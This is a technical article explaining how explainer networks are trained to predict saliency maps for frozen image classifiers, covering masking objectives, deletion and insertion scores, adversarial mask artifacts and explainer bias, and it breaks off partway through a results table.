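# Networks trained to predict saliency maps for image classifiers

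## What a saliency map is and why a network is trained to predict one

A saliency map marks the parts of an image that an image classifier relied on for a decision. The classifier is a neural network that takes in an image and outputs a probability for each class on a fixed list, such as "polar bear" or "street sign", but gives no reasons for them. People who use classifiers in medicine or driverless cars often need to know what a prediction is based on, and saliency maps are the main way to show it. Some methods calculate the map from signals inside the classifier. Others run the classifier on many altered copies of the image. A third group trains a second neural network, the explainer, to output the map directly.

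### What the classifier outputs and what the map claims

A typical classifier receives a photograph, such as one of a polar bear on snow, as a grid of 224 by 224 pixels with three colour values each. If its classes come from ImageNet, the standard collection of labelled photographs in this field, it outputs 1,000 probabilities, perhaps 0.90 for "polar bear" with the remainder spread over the other 999. A saliency map for "polar bear" is a grid of numbers laid over the photograph, where each number is an estimate of how much that spot mattered to the 0.90. Software usually displays the numbers as colours. Such heatmaps are the most common way of highlighting image regions, according to *A Survey on Interpretability in Visual Recognition* (2025). When the numbers run from 0 to 1 and are used to keep or remove pixels, the map is called a mask.

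Each saliency map is for one class score, so one photograph can have many maps. *RISE* (Petsiuk, Das and Saenko, 2018) gives the example of a photograph of two birds that a classifier scored 100% for "bird" and 39% for "person". The map for "person" showed that most of the evidence for this mistake came from the bird on the left.

Dabkowski and Gal (2017) give a cautionary example in *Real Time Image Saliency for Black Box Classifiers*. If "polar bear" is the only class in the training set whose photographs contain snow, a classifier could get every polar bear right by detecting snow and ignoring the bear. Its accuracy would not reveal this, but a good saliency map would, by marking the snow.

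Faithfulness is the degree to which a map reflects what the classifier uses, and it is hard to judge by eye. In the example, a map that neatly outlined the bear would look better to almost anyone, but it would be wrong for this classifier. Scoring maps against the object's true position has a similar problem. Gomez and Mouchère (2023) point out in *Computing and evaluating saliency maps for image classification* that such a test penalises a faithful map whenever the classifier relies on the background. Zhang, Torres and colleagues (2023) also found evidence in *Opti-CAM* that locating objects well and explaining the classifier well do not necessarily go together.

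### Three ways to obtain a map

Propagation methods compute a saliency map by sending a signal through the classifier. The simplest uses the gradient, which measures how much the "polar bear" score would change if each pixel changed slightly. This takes one forward pass and one backward pass. *Interpretable Explanations of Black Boxes by Meaningful Perturbation* (Fong and Vedaldi, 2017) shows that for a linear classifier, f(x) = ⟨w, x⟩ + b, the gradient is w for every image, so it contains no information about any particular one. The problem is less severe in deep networks but still present, which may be why gradient maps often highlight regions that contain nothing relevant.

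Class activation mapping, or CAM, works from the classifier's last convolutional layer instead. That layer produces a stack of coarse grids, each responding to some visual pattern, and CAM adds them up using each grid's weight in the class score. Its successor, Grad-CAM, takes the weights from gradients, which lets it work on more kinds of network. Propagation methods are fast, but Schinagl, Fruhwirth-Reisinger and colleagues (2026) note in *Learn to Rank* that many suit only certain architectures and that relying on gradients can bias the map toward edges and textures.

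Perturbation methods change the image and watch the output. RISE, the method of Petsiuk and colleagues, needs no access to the classifier's internals. It generates thousands of random masks, dims the photograph with each, records the "polar bear" probability each time, and averages the masks using those probabilities as weights:

S(λ) ≈ (1 / (E[M] · N)) · Σᵢ f(I ⊙ Mᵢ) · Mᵢ(λ)

Here, I is the image, Mᵢ is one of N random masks, Mᵢ(λ) is its value at pixel λ, ⊙ multiplies pixel by pixel, and E[M] corrects for how often a mask keeps a pixel. A pixel gets a high value if the classifier tends to stay confident when that pixel is visible. The method measures the effect of changing the input, so it gives firmer causal evidence than a gradient does.

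This requires running the classifier many times for each image. Petsiuk and colleagues used 4,000 masks per image for one classifier and 8,000 for another. LIME, an earlier method that switches patches of the image on and off and fits a linear model to the results, needs 15,000 runs per image by Gomez and Mouchère's count and 5,000 by Fong and Vedaldi's, while the RISE comparison used 1,000. Instead of trying random masks, Fong and Vedaldi's method starts with a circular mask and improves it by gradient descent. This takes 300 steps and has to be repeated from scratch for each new image.

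The third family moves this work into training. In a common version, an explainer takes an image and produces a mask, the mask changes the image, and the classifier scores the result. Training then adjusts the explainer so that it produces better masks. The classifier is usually frozen, meaning its weights stay fixed. Other explainers are trained to reproduce maps made by a slower method. Either way, the trained explainer needs only one pass per image, and Dabkowski and Gal's masking network handles more than a hundred images a second.

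### What amortization changes

Researchers call this an amortized explanation, by analogy with spreading the cost of a purchase over its years of use. Schinagl and colleagues report times for explaining a vision transformer, a network that processes an image as a sequence of small patches. MDA, a method that searches for the best ordering of patches separately for each image, took 13.645 seconds per map, while their explainer took 0.016 seconds. At those rates, the 50,000 images of the ImageNet validation set would take roughly 190 hours with MDA and 13 minutes with the explainer.

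Training the explainer took about 4.5 hours on four graphics processors, so it saves time over MDA only after about 1,200 maps. Against faster perturbation methods, the break-even point is about 14,000 maps for one that needs 1.167 seconds per map and about 19,000 for one that needs 0.860 seconds. For a few hundred images, running the search is probably the better choice. Grad-CAM took 0.014 seconds and needs no training, so the explainer is preferable to it only if it produces better maps.

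Dabkowski and Gal observe that a mask fitted to one image tends to overfit it, and that the heavy smoothing needed to prevent this makes the mask blurry. A network trained to predict masks, or explainer, uses the same weights for many images, so it should be less able to overfit any one of them. The drawbacks appear to be practical. Each new classifier normally requires a new explainer, and training requires a representative set of images, which may not be publicly available for a proprietary classifier.

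### The data and the networks

Hardly any datasets include correct saliency maps to learn from. Most have image-level labels, which identify what an image shows but not where it is. Our photograph is labeled "polar bear" but has no box or outline around the animal. The explainer in *What You See is What You Classify* (2022), for instance, learns from the classifier and the images and class labels used to train that classifier.

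Most explainers are encoder-decoder networks. The encoder shrinks the image in stages to a small grid of features that summarise its content, and the decoder expands that grid into a full-sized map. The encoder loses much of the fine detail, so a U-Net adds skip connections, which carry detail from each encoder stage directly to the matching decoder stage. *Spatial Attention Noise Masking for Causally Sufficient Interpretability* (Formby, Wang and Smith, 2026) uses a U-Net so that its masks keep fine structure.

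An autoencoder has the same overall shape as an encoder-decoder, but it is trained to compress its own input and then restore it. *Towards a general framework for improving the performance of classifiers* (2024) describes both options, an autoencoder that compresses finished explanations or an encoder-decoder that learns to go from an image to its explanation. A generator is a network that produces new image content. Given the photograph with the bear cut out, it could fill the hole with plausible snow.

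### Sufficient regions and destroying regions

A region of an image can be "important" in at least two senses, which Dabkowski and Gal define. The smallest sufficient region is the smallest part of the image that allows a confident classification on its own. Testing it requires a masked-in image, which keeps only the marked region. The smallest destroying region is the smallest part whose removal prevents a confident classification, so testing it requires a masked-out image, with the marked region removed.

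The sufficient region and the destroying region can look very different. In Dabkowski and Gal's example, a photograph of seals, the sufficient region is a small patch showing part of one seal's face and its whiskers. A person would struggle to recognise it, yet the classifier remained over 90% confident. The destroying region is much larger, since it has to remove all the evidence for seals. Similarly, if a classifier detects polar bears by the snow around them, one patch of snow might be sufficient, but a mask would have to cover nearly all of the snow to destroy the prediction.

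Fong and Vedaldi turn both ideas into searches for a mask m, in which 1 keeps a pixel and 0 removes it. Φ(x; m) is the image x after masking, and f_c is the score of class c. Their "preservation game" minimises λ‖m‖₁ − f_c(Φ(x; m)), keeping as little as possible while the score stays high. Their "deletion game" minimises λ‖1 − m‖₁ + f_c(Φ(x; m)), removing as little as possible while the score falls. The number λ sets how heavily the size of the kept or removed region counts.

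All of this assumes that pixels can simply be removed, and they cannot. A classifier needs a full grid of values, so something has to take the place of whatever the mask takes out. With A as this replacement image, the masked image is

Φ(x; m) = x ⊙ m + A ⊙ (1 − m)

and A may be black, a blurred copy, noise or generated content. Every choice adds evidence of its own. Dabkowski and Gal's example is a green filling, which a classifier may take for grass and so raise the score of "giraffe". In the polar bear photograph, a white filling would be a particularly bad idea.

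### The deletion and insertion curves

A saliency map ranks every pixel, and testing only one cut-off would ignore most of that ranking. Petsiuk and colleagues therefore introduced two scores that use the whole ranking. For the deletion curve, they remove pixels from most to least important and record the class probability after each step. If the map is accurate, the probability drops sharply early on, so the area under the curve is small. For the insertion curve, they start from a heavily blurred image and restore the original pixels in the same order. The probability should then rise early, so a larger area is better.

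Suppose the polar bear photograph divides into five equal parts: two of snow, two of bear and one of sky. The classifier relies on snow and gives the intact image a "polar bear" probability of 0.90. One saliency map ranks snow first, then bear, then sky. Another ranks bear first, then snow, then sky. With made-up but typical values, the probability changes as follows.

| Share of image changed | Deletion, snow first | Deletion, bear first | Insertion, snow first | Insertion, bear first |
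|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 0.40 | 0.88 | 0.45 | 0.05 |
| 40% | 0.10 | 0.84 | 0.80 | 0.08 |
| 60% | 0.06 | 0.36 | 0.84 | 0.50 |
| 80% | 0.04 | 0.04 | 0.88 | 0.88 |
| 100% | 0.02 | 0.02 | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| Average | 0.124 | 0.428 | 0.774 | 0.482 |

In the formula that Schinagl and colleagues use, the area under a curve is the average of its column. The map that starts with the snow scores better on both deletion (0.124 against 0.428, where lower is better) and insertion (0.774 against 0.482, where higher is better), although the other map locates the polar bear. The scores deliberately exclude human opinion about where the bear is, which makes them more relevant to faithfulness than any comparison with hand-drawn boxes.

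One weakness of deletion and insertion scores is that they depend on the replacement image. Petsiuk and colleagues had to use a different one for each score. For deletion they used a constant colour instead of blur, because a good classifier can often reconstruct a small blurred patch from its surroundings. For insertion they avoided a constant background, because a classifier may mistake an oval region with sharp edges on a plain canvas for a balloon. In Schinagl and colleagues' results, the same explainer has a deletion score of 0.120 with black as the replacement and 0.162 with blur. Scores from two papers are therefore comparable only if both papers used the same replacement.

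*Learning Quantifiable Visual Explanations Without Ground-Truth* (Singh, Barsky and colleagues, 2026) identifies two further problems. On a synthetic image of handwritten digits, a mask covering about a quarter of the picture had an insertion score of 0.981, and one covering almost nine tenths of it had 0.986. The deletion scores hardly differed either. Both curves depend on the order of the pixels, so a map that marks far too much can still score well as long as the right pixels come first. Deletion also assumes a single correct region. If a classifier can recognise our photograph from either the bear or the snow alone, deleting the bear leaves the probability high, and a map that marks the bear scores badly even though the bear is real evidence.

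### Whose knowledge the map shows

The main reason to be careful with an explainer's maps is that the explainer is itself a trained vision model. It sees many photographs labelled "polar bear" during training, and it often builds on a network that was already trained separately. Schinagl and colleagues' explainer, for example, is built on DINOv3, a large vision network. An explainer trained this way may well be able to find the bear in a photograph even if the classifier ignores the bear. Dabkowski and Gal conceded in 2017 that their masking network "might have biases of its own".

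Training against the classifier pushes the explainer toward marking the parts of the image the classifier relies on. If the classifier relies on snow, a mask that keeps only the bear will get a low score, and training will adjust the explainer. But this correction happens only during training. The finished explainer draws a map for a new photograph in a single pass, without using the classifier.

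Schinagl and colleagues retrained a classifier after adding a small white circle to every training image of sunglasses, and its accuracy on sunglasses images with the circle rose to 100%. They then applied to it an explainer that had trained against the original classifier. The explainer's first maps marked the usual features of the class. The circle emerged only as they adjusted the explainer on each image, for up to five steps, using the retrained classifier's responses. The explainer was trained before the shortcut existed, so this doesn't prove that explainers fail on the classifiers they were trained for. But it does mean that a clean outline of a polar bear could appear because the classifier relied on the bear or because the explainer learned what polar bears look like.

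## Training a masking network against a frozen classifier

Dabkowski and Gal's method was one of the first to train an explainer instead of searching for a new mask for every image, and later masking networks follow much of its design. Training requires gradients through the frozen classifier, so the explainer can't be trained against a classifier that only returns probabilities, such as a commercial online service, even though Dabkowski and Gal call the classifiers black boxes.

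### The four-term objective

Fong and Vedaldi treat preservation and deletion as two separate games. Dabkowski and Gal want a single mask that does well at both, so they combine them. For a class c, training minimises

L(m) = λ₁ · TV(m) + λ₂ · AV(m) − log f_c(Φ(x; m)) + λ₃ · f_c(Φ(x; 1 − m))^λ₄

As before, Φ(x; m) is the masked-in image, Φ(x; 1 − m) is the masked-out image, and f_c is the classifier's probability for the class. TV(m), the total variation, is the sum of squared differences between neighbouring mask values, so it is low for smooth masks. AV(m) is the average mask value, roughly the share of the image the mask keeps. For ImageNet, Dabkowski and Gal set λ₁ = 10, λ₂ = 0.001, λ₃ = 5 and λ₄ = 0.3.

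The masked-in term, −log p, is 0.11 when the classifier gives the masked-in image a probability of 0.90, and 4.61 when the probability is 0.01. The masked-out term, 5 × p^0.3, is about 4.06 at p = 0.5 and 1.26 at p = 0.01. Without the exponent, it would be 0.05 at p = 0.01, and lowering the probability further would barely reduce the loss. With the exponent, the slope at 0.01 is about 15 times the slope at 0.5, so removing evidence still reduces the loss when little is left.

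The table below returns to the classifier that recognises polar bears by the snow. It reuses the made-up probabilities from that example, where snow and bear each fill two fifths of the photograph. It leaves out smoothness, and the last column adds an area term with a made-up weight of 4.

| Mask keeps | Masked-in probability | Masked-out probability | Masked-in term | Masked-out term | Sum | Sum with area |
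|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All the snow | 0.80 | 0.10 | 0.22 | 2.51 | 2.73 | 4.33 |
| Half the snow | 0.45 | 0.40 | 0.80 | 3.80 | 4.60 | 5.40 |
| The bear | 0.08 | 0.84 | 2.53 | 4.75 | 7.27 | 8.87 |
| Whole image | 0.90 | 0.02 | 0.11 | 1.55 | 1.65 | 5.65 |
| Nothing | 0.02 | 0.90 | 3.91 | 4.84 | 8.76 | 8.76 |

Without the area term, the best mask would keep the whole image, which explains nothing. Adding the term gives the snow mask the lowest loss. If the masked-out term is removed, the masked-in and area terms alone give a loss of 1.60 for a mask over half the snow and 1.82 for one over all of it, so the explainer would learn to mark just enough evidence and leave the rest unmarked. Without the masked-in term, a mask only has to disrupt the prediction, which it can often do without covering any real evidence. The smoothness term mainly guards against such masks.

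Experiments by Phang, Park and Geras (2020) support using both classification terms. In *Investigating and Simplifying Masking-based Saliency Map Methods for Model Interpretability*, they trained a series of explainers for a ResNet-50 classifier, changing one design choice at a time. They compared the explainers mainly by localisation error, the share of images on which a box drawn from the map fails to match the true object box. With a frozen classifier, explainers trained on only one classification term had errors of 39.7% to 41.2%. Combining masked-in and masked-out terms reduced the error to 38.0% when the masked-out term lowered the class probability, as Dabkowski and Gal's does, and to 35.7% when the masked-out term instead maximised entropy, spreading the classifier's probabilities as evenly as possible over all classes.

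The masks also differed in size, with an average value of about 0.12 for the class-probability version and 0.36 for the entropy version. One likely reason is that a small artifact can move probability from the true class to another, whereas spreading probability evenly requires removing the evidence for every class. The entropy version is probably the better starting point for anyone building an explainer today.

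### Why the weights are hard to set

New implementations of Dabkowski and Gal's method need to tune their own loss weights, because the original code probably scaled two terms differently from the printed formulas. AV(m) never exceeds 1, so at the printed weight of 0.001, keeping the whole image adds at most 0.001 to the loss. The sharp outline of a square 100 pixels wide has a total variation of 400, which adds 4,000 at the printed weight of 10. These weights would rule out sharp masks, yet the published masks are sharp.

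Phang and colleagues found it very helpful to tune the area weight separately for masked-in and masked-out images. They also applied the area penalty to a masked-in image only if the classifier still recognised it, and to a masked-out image only if the classifier no longer did. This keeps the penalty from shrinking a mask that does not yet contain enough evidence.

However, tuning the weights does not explain what they mean. Fong, Patrick and Vedaldi (2019) object in *Understanding Deep Networks via Extremal Perturbations and Smooth Masks* that classifier response, mask area and smoothness have no common unit. Different weights produce different masks, and the objective provides no way to tell which is right. Their method works on one image at a time. For each of several fixed areas, from 5% to 80% of the image, it finds the mask that gives the highest class score. The explanation is the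 smallest of these masks that reaches a chosen score. For a photograph of a porcupine, keeping about 15% of the image produced a higher score than the intact photograph, and removing about 20% lowered the score about as much as blurring the whole image.

Schinagl and colleagues' explainer avoids the area weight in another way. It also combines a frozen pretrained encoder with a trained decoder and learns from a frozen classifier, but its objective is the deletion score minus the insertion score. Both scores average over masks of many sizes, so there is no need to choose one size. However, they depend on sorting, which has no useful gradient because a small change in a map value usually leaves the order unchanged and otherwise flips it abruptly. Schinagl and colleagues replace the sort with a smooth approximation in which each region belongs partly to several ranks. This approach leaves fewer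 weights to justify, but deletion and insertion can no longer serve as independent tests of the result.

### The network and its class selector

Dabkowski and Gal's explainer is a U-Net whose encoder is a ResNet-50, a common image classifier, already trained on ImageNet. Training updates only the weights outside the encoder. For a 224 by 224 photograph, the encoder's deepest output is a 7 by 7 grid, with a long list of features at each position.

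The user specifies which class to explain through a class selector. For each class s, the explainer learns a list of numbers C_s, called an embedding, and compares it with the features X_ij at every grid position:

Y_ij = X_ij · σ(X_ijᵀ C_s)

The sigmoid function σ converts the comparison score into a value between 0 and 1. A score of 3 gives 0.95, so the features at that position pass through almost unchanged, while a score of −3 gives 0.05 and nearly erases them. This step roughly locates the object. The decoder then doubles the resolution several times, and the U-Net's skip connections supply the detail.

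The masking network's last layer outputs two values per position, C₀ and C₁, and the mask is |C₀| / (|C₀| + |C₁|). Dabkowski and Gal chose this formula because the network did not train properly with the standard sigmoid and tanh functions. The mask is 56 by 56, and they enlarge it by a factor of four to fit the photograph.

In early attempts, Dabkowski and Gal always supplied the correct label during training, and the explainer learned to ignore the class selector and mark the dominant object in every image. This works as long as the label matches the dominant object, but given the label "desk" for a photograph of a cat on a desk, such an explainer would mark the cat.

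To solve this, they supplied a fake label 30% of the time and applied only the area term in those cases. With a fake label, the explainer can reduce its loss only by outputting an empty mask, and it must use the selector to detect these cases. In their examples, the trained explainer left the cat out of the mask when they selected "desk", and it output an empty mask when they selected "street sign" for an image without one.

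But training with fake labels also gives the explainer information that doesn't come from the classifier. During training, the correct mask is empty whenever the selected class is not the image's label, whatever probability the classifier gives that class. In the earlier RISE example, the classifier gave a photograph of two birds a 39% score for "person". An explainer trained with fake labels could well return an empty mask for "person", which would hide the mistake a user wants to investigate. Dabkowski and Gal also suggest speeding up training by directly pushing the highest sigmoid value up for correct labels and down for fake ones, which amounts to training the explainer to recognise the classes itself.

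### Adversarial masks and replacement images

An adversarial mask changes the classifier's output through small artifacts instead of by removing evidence. Suppose the replacement image is black and every mask value lies between 0 and 0.02. The masked-out image keeps at least 98% of each pixel's brightness and looks untouched, but if the tiny differences form the right pattern, the classifier's confidence in its original prediction can drop sharply. Dabkowski and Gal show this with a photograph that a classifier confidently recognised as a tabby cat until they applied an almost invisible mask. Such a mask has a very low area and a very good masked-out score, but it doesn't show where the evidence is.

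Per-image searches have the same problem. In one of Fong and Vedaldi's examples, the mask for a cup added structured swirls along the rim. In another, the mask introduced sharp artifacts in the sky instead of removing the pole. To prevent this, they shifted the mask randomly by a few pixels at each step, so that no pattern could depend on exact alignment. They also penalised total variation and optimised a 28 by 28 mask, which they enlarged and blurred.

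A smoothness penalty is not enough by itself, because total variation squares each difference and so penalizes faint patterns only slightly. A checkerboard of 0 and 0.02 over a full 224 by 224 mask has a total variation of about 40, a tenth of that of the sharp square above. The low resolution of Dabkowski and Gal's masks probably helps more against such patterns, since a 56 by 56 mask cannot contain a pixel-level checkerboard.

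The choice of replacement image also matters. If it is a blurred copy of the photograph, the mask can only add blur, which makes sharp artifacts much harder to produce. However, blur leaves a lot of evidence in scenes made of large, smooth shapes, such as seashores and mountains. A random colour with noise removes that evidence and is unpredictable, but it brings back sharp contrasts. Dabkowski and Gal therefore draw a new replacement image each time they apply a mask, using a strongly blurred copy half the time and a random colour with noise otherwise. The explainer then cannot predict what will appear where the mask is low. They report that this greatly improved the masks, but they give no figures. In Phang and colleagues' experiments, switching from black to blur barely changed the localisation error for a frozen classifier (36.1% against 36.2%). They did not test random switching, so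 the two findings are compatible.

More recent methods have extended these defences. In *What Pixels Are Enough?*, Trędowicz, Struski and colleagues (2026) search for a separate mask for each image and fill the removed areas with a mixture of two copies of the image, one blurred and the other heavily distorted by warping, flipping and recolouring. The distorted copy keeps the mask from relying on colours and textures that survive blurring. Schinagl and colleagues average their map over the cells of a grid before ranking, and change the grid's size and position at each training step. The cells are 8 to 32 pixels wide, which largely prevents patterns in individual pixels.

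*EXP-CAM* (2025) trains a U-Net to output binary masks. The masked image must produce similar outputs to the original and, as an added constraint, similar activations at several layers of the frozen classifier. An artifact that only reproduces the final probability would violate this constraint. In one example, a photograph of an Entlebucher dog, the mask kept only about 5% of the pixels, mostly on the dog. A mask that sparse still needs checking with a different replacement image, because isolated pixels create patterns of their own.

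Dabkowski and Gal expected the explainer's shared weights to make adversarial masks less likely, but acknowledged that the explainer could still learn them. Phang and colleagues also warned that masks can be adversarial when the classifier is frozen. They preferred to keep training the classifier on masked images, which changes what the map explains.

### The localisation results

Dabkowski and Gal trained separate explainers for three ImageNet classifiers, each on 250,000 training images. To test localisation, they gave each explainer the correct label, kept every pixel with a mask value above 0.5, and drew the tightest box around those pixels. They counted a box as correct if its overlap with a true object box was more than half of the total area the two boxes covered. The localisation error was 39.8% for the explainer of AlexNet, the oldest and weakest of the three classifiers, 36.9% for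 GoogLeNet and 36.7% for ResNet-50. The explainers were trained without boxes but came close to the 34.3% error of a network trained on true boxes.

On GoogLeNet, Fong and Vedaldi's per-image optimisation had an error of 43.1%, about six points higher than Dabkowski and Gal's explainer. This is weak evidence that training an explainer works better than searching for each mask, because the methods also differed in other ways. Dabkowski and Gal's explainer received the correct label, whereas Fong and Vedaldi's masks suppressed the classifier's top five predicted classes. The explainer also had a pretrained encoder and a two-sided objective. However, Fong and Vedaldi tuned the cut-off for their boxes on separate images, while Dabkowski and Gal used a fixed one. Fong and Vedaldi had not expected to do especially well, since the deletion game is designed to find the smallest essential part of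 an object, and a box around a small part is usually wrong.

The final version of Dabkowski and Gal's paper similarly notes that recognising a dog usually requires only its head, while the true box includes the legs and tail. If the dog's box is 150 pixels wide and high and the head's is 60, the overlap is 16% of the combined area, and a perfectly faithful map counts as an error. ImageNet photographs also tend to have one large object in the middle. Using the same centred box, covering half the image, for every photograph gave an error of 46.3% in Dabkowski and Gal's test, lower than the 48.1% for class activation mapping. In Phang and colleagues' test, on different images, a centred half-area mask had an error of 68.1%, so localisation errors from different papers are not directly comparable.

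These scores are now mainly of historical interest, because per-image methods have improved greatly. Trędowicz and colleagues kept only the top 10% of pixels in each image and filled in the rest. With their maps, a vision transformer still gave the target class an average probability of 74.2%, compared with 23.7% with Fong, Patrick and Vedaldi's 2019 method. Trędowicz and colleagues' search took 49.4 seconds per image in this test. A shorter search took 4.9 seconds and raised the average to 79.6%, apparently because longer searches produce masks too sparse to rank a full 10% of the pixels.

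Trained explainers have also improved. Schinagl and colleagues' explainer matched MDA, the slow per-image search described earlier, on insertion (0.611 for both) and beat it on deletion (0.138 against 0.156). Both methods optimise these scores directly, so this comparison is fairer than the one from 2017. The lasting advantage of training an explainer is speed, and claims that it produces better maps need to be tested case by case.

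### The crop-based saliency metric

Because localisation is such an indirect test, Dabkowski and Gal proposed a metric that uses the classifier itself. They draw the tightest box around the marked region, crop the photograph to that box, enlarge the crop to the classifier's input size and record the probability p of the class. If a is the crop's share of the image, the score is

s(a, p) = log(max(a, 0.05)) − log(p)

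Lower scores are better. A crop that covers a quarter of the image and receives a probability of 0.80 scores −1.39 + 0.22 = −1.16, while the whole image with the same probability would score 0.22. Above the 5% floor, halving the area lowers the score by the same amount as doubling the probability. Cropping also removes the problem of adversarial masks, since the classifier sees an ordinary piece of the photograph with nothing blended in.

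| GoogLeNet | Localisation error | Saliency metric |
|---|---|---|
| True object boxes | 0% | 0.284 |
| Dabkowski and Gal's explainer | 36.9% | 0.318 |
| Excitation backprop (a propagation method) | 39.0% | 0.415 |
| Gradient | 41.7% | 0.451 |
| Centred box, half the image | 46.3% | 0.645 |
| Whole image | 59.7% | 1.366 |

All the averages are positive because misclassified images raise them sharply. A quarter-size crop with a probability of 0.001 scores 5.52, enough to outweigh four crops like the one above. The average therefore depends on the classifier's accuracy as well as on the maps. Dabkowski and Gal interpret the small gap between their explainer and the true boxes as a sign that the explainer's boxes are about as interpretable as the true ones.

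In the reviews published by NIPS (2017), the conference that accepted the paper, one reviewer pointed out a problem with this metric. Enlarging a small crop changes the object's size and often its proportions, so a low probability may mean only that the classifier handles unusual sizes badly. The final paper accepts that the metric works best for classifiers that are largely insensitive to scale and aspect ratio.

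In Phang and colleagues' tests, the centred half-area mask scored −0.09 on the metric, better than nearly all the explainers they trained. The metric also works poorly for background evidence. If a classifier relies on snow all around a polar bear, the tightest box around the snow also contains the bear and may cover the whole photograph, in which case a faithful map would score the same as one that marks everything.

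### Biases from the explainer itself

The same reviewer wrote that it was unclear whose saliency the maps showed, because so much seemed to depend on the masking network. Dabkowski and Gal partly concede this at the end of the paper, where they say that the network may be biased. They add that, according to their metrics, such biases did not seem to affect its ability to find biases in classifiers. But neither metric tests that ability, and the localisation metric favours an explainer that marks the bear even when the classifier relies on the snow.

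The pretrained encoder is a source of bias because it had learned the same 1,000 classes before the explainer was trained. Even the explainer for AlexNet therefore uses the features of a much stronger classifier. Dabkowski and Gal said they used the encoder to speed up training. To show that it isn't essential, they trained a smaller explainer from scratch on CIFAR-10, which contains 32 by 32 pixel images in ten classes, for a classifier with 92% accuracy. The objects were easy to recognise in the masked images. A pretrained encoder therefore can't be the only reason for clean masks, but the new explainer still learned from labelled images, and a recognisable object is not evidence that the classifier used it.

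Of the three ImageNet explainers, the one for AlexNet marked larger regions than those for GoogLeNet and ResNet-50, possibly because AlexNet needs more evidence to recognise an object. All three had the same design and encoder, so the difference suggests that the classifier influences the maps. The masks for GoogLeNet and ResNet-50 were very similar, however, either because the two classifiers rely on the same regions or because the shared encoder and labels determined most of the result.

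Per-image searches, which involve no second network, suggest that classifiers can differ considerably. Trędowicz and colleagues compared masks for a vision transformer and a convolutional network on the same photographs and found a correlation of only 0.27. Repeated searches on the same classifier had a correlation of about 0.84, so random variation does not explain the low correlation between the two networks. GoogLeNet and ResNet-50 may well have more in common, since both are convolutional. Running a per-image search on both would directly test whether their explainers' masks are more alike than they should be.

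## Maps for each class and maps built from the classifier's features

Dabkowski and Gal's explainer maps one class at a time, which the user has to specify, and processes the photograph with its own encoder. Some later explainers output a separate map for every class at once. Others have no encoder and use the feature maps that the frozen classifier has already computed. This makes them less able to use information that the classifier doesn't extract, but it usually makes their maps coarser.

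### One class at a time or all at once

An explainer with a class selector outputs one map per pass, however many classes there are. Schinagl and colleagues' explainer also works this way, taking an image and a target class as input. But comparing maps for several candidate classes takes several passes, and Dabkowski and Gal found that the explainer uses the selector only if training forces it to.

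An explainer that outputs a separate map for each class doesn't take a class selector as input, so it can't ignore one, but its output is much larger. For the 1,000 ImageNet classes, maps of 224 by 224 pixels contain about 50 million values per photograph, compared with under 800,000 for maps of 28 by 28. Full-resolution maps for every class are therefore better suited to classifiers with few classes.

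Stalder, Perraudin and colleagues trained an explainer of this kind in *What You See is What You Classify*. They used VOC-2007, a collection of everyday photographs with 20 classes, and the larger COCO-2014. Photographs in both often have several labels. The explainer is DeepLabV3, a network designed for segmentation (assigning a class to every pixel). They trained it from scratch because pretraining on segmentation would have given it information about object outlines. Training from scratch removes one source of outside information that Dabkowski and Gal's explainer had, although the labels are still another. The explainer produces a separate mask for each class, and the masks may overlap.

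### Merging the class masks

For each training image, Stalder and colleagues merge the masks of all labelled classes into a target mask, m, and the masks of all other classes into a non-target mask, n, by taking the largest value at each pixel. The labels come from the dataset, not from the classifier's predictions. The classifier then scores a masked-in image, made with m, and a masked-out image, made with 1 − m.

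Suppose a photograph labelled "dog" and "person" shows a dog partly on its owner's lap, with a woolly rug behind them. The table divides the photograph into four equal parts and uses made-up mask values. "Cat" and "sheep" stand for all the unlabelled classes.

| Part of the image | Dog | Person | Target mask m | Cat | Sheep | Non-target mask n |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dog's head | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.9 | 0.4 | 0.0 | 0.4 |
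| Dog on the lap | 0.6 | 0.7 | 0.7 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| Person's face | 0.0 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Woolly rug | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Average | 0.40 | 0.45 | 0.65 | 0.125 | 0.15 | 0.25 |

Swapping the dog and person masks would leave m and the whole loss for this photograph unchanged, so the explainer has to learn from other photographs which mask belongs to the dog. When "dog" is the only label, the person mask counts towards n, which training shrinks, so the dog mask has to mark the region to keep. The classifier's responses determine how much of the image the masks must keep in total, and the labels determine which class's mask keeps each region. If two classes always appeared together, their masks would end up interchangeable.

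The loss has four terms:

L = L_c + λ_e · L_e + λ_a · L_a + λ_tv · L_tv

The classification term, L_c, is the binary cross-entropy on the masked-in image. It rises if the classifier misses the dog or the person, or if it reports a class not among the labels, such as a sheep. The entropy term, L_e, rewards evenly spread probabilities on the masked-out image, as in the version that did best in Phang and colleagues' tests.

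The area term, L_a, is the sum of the average value of m, the average value of n, and a penalty B averaged over the labelled classes. B penalises a class mask whose area is below a minimum or above a maximum. With made-up limits of 25% and 50%, at least one of the four parts should have the value 1 and at least two should have 0. The dog mask's values, from highest to lowest, are 0.9, 0.6, 0.1 and 0.0. The first is 0.1 too low and the third is 0.1 too high, so B is 0.2 / 4 = 0.05. The 0.6 adds nothing to B. For the person mask, B is 0.075, so the average B is 0.0625 and the area term is 0.65 + 0.25 + 0.0625 ≈ 0.96.

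The smoothness term, L_tv, sums the absolute differences between neighbouring mask values, whereas Dabkowski and Gal square them. This penalizes faint patterns more heavily. The penalty for the checkerboard of 0 and 0.02 described earlier is now five times the penalty for the outline of a sharp square, instead of a tenth of it. The replacement image offers less protection because it is always black, and Stalder and colleagues note that their classifiers give fairly high scores to every class when the whole image is black.

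### Results on VOC-2007 and COCO-2014

One of their tests checks whether the masks differ between classes. On VOC photographs containing cats, a VGG-16 classifier (an older convolutional network) gave "cat" an average probability of 73%. When only the region in the explainer's cat mask was kept, the average was 61%. With the dog mask, it was 6%, close to the 5% of a uniform guess over 20 classes. The averages for the cat and dog masks were 44% and 9% with Grad-CAM, and 50% and 42% with RISE. Some of the explainer's advantage probably comes from near-empty masks for absent classes, which the penalty on n directly trains it to produce, whereas RISE always marks something.

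The other main test compares the merged masks with hand-drawn object outlines. Each cell below gives pixel accuracy, then the overlap between mask and object as a share of their combined area, both in percent.

| Mask | VOC, VGG-16 | VOC, ResNet-50 | COCO, VGG-16 | COCO, ResNet-50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Empty | 66.3 / 0 | 66.3 / 0 | 70.4 / 0 | 70.4 / 0 |
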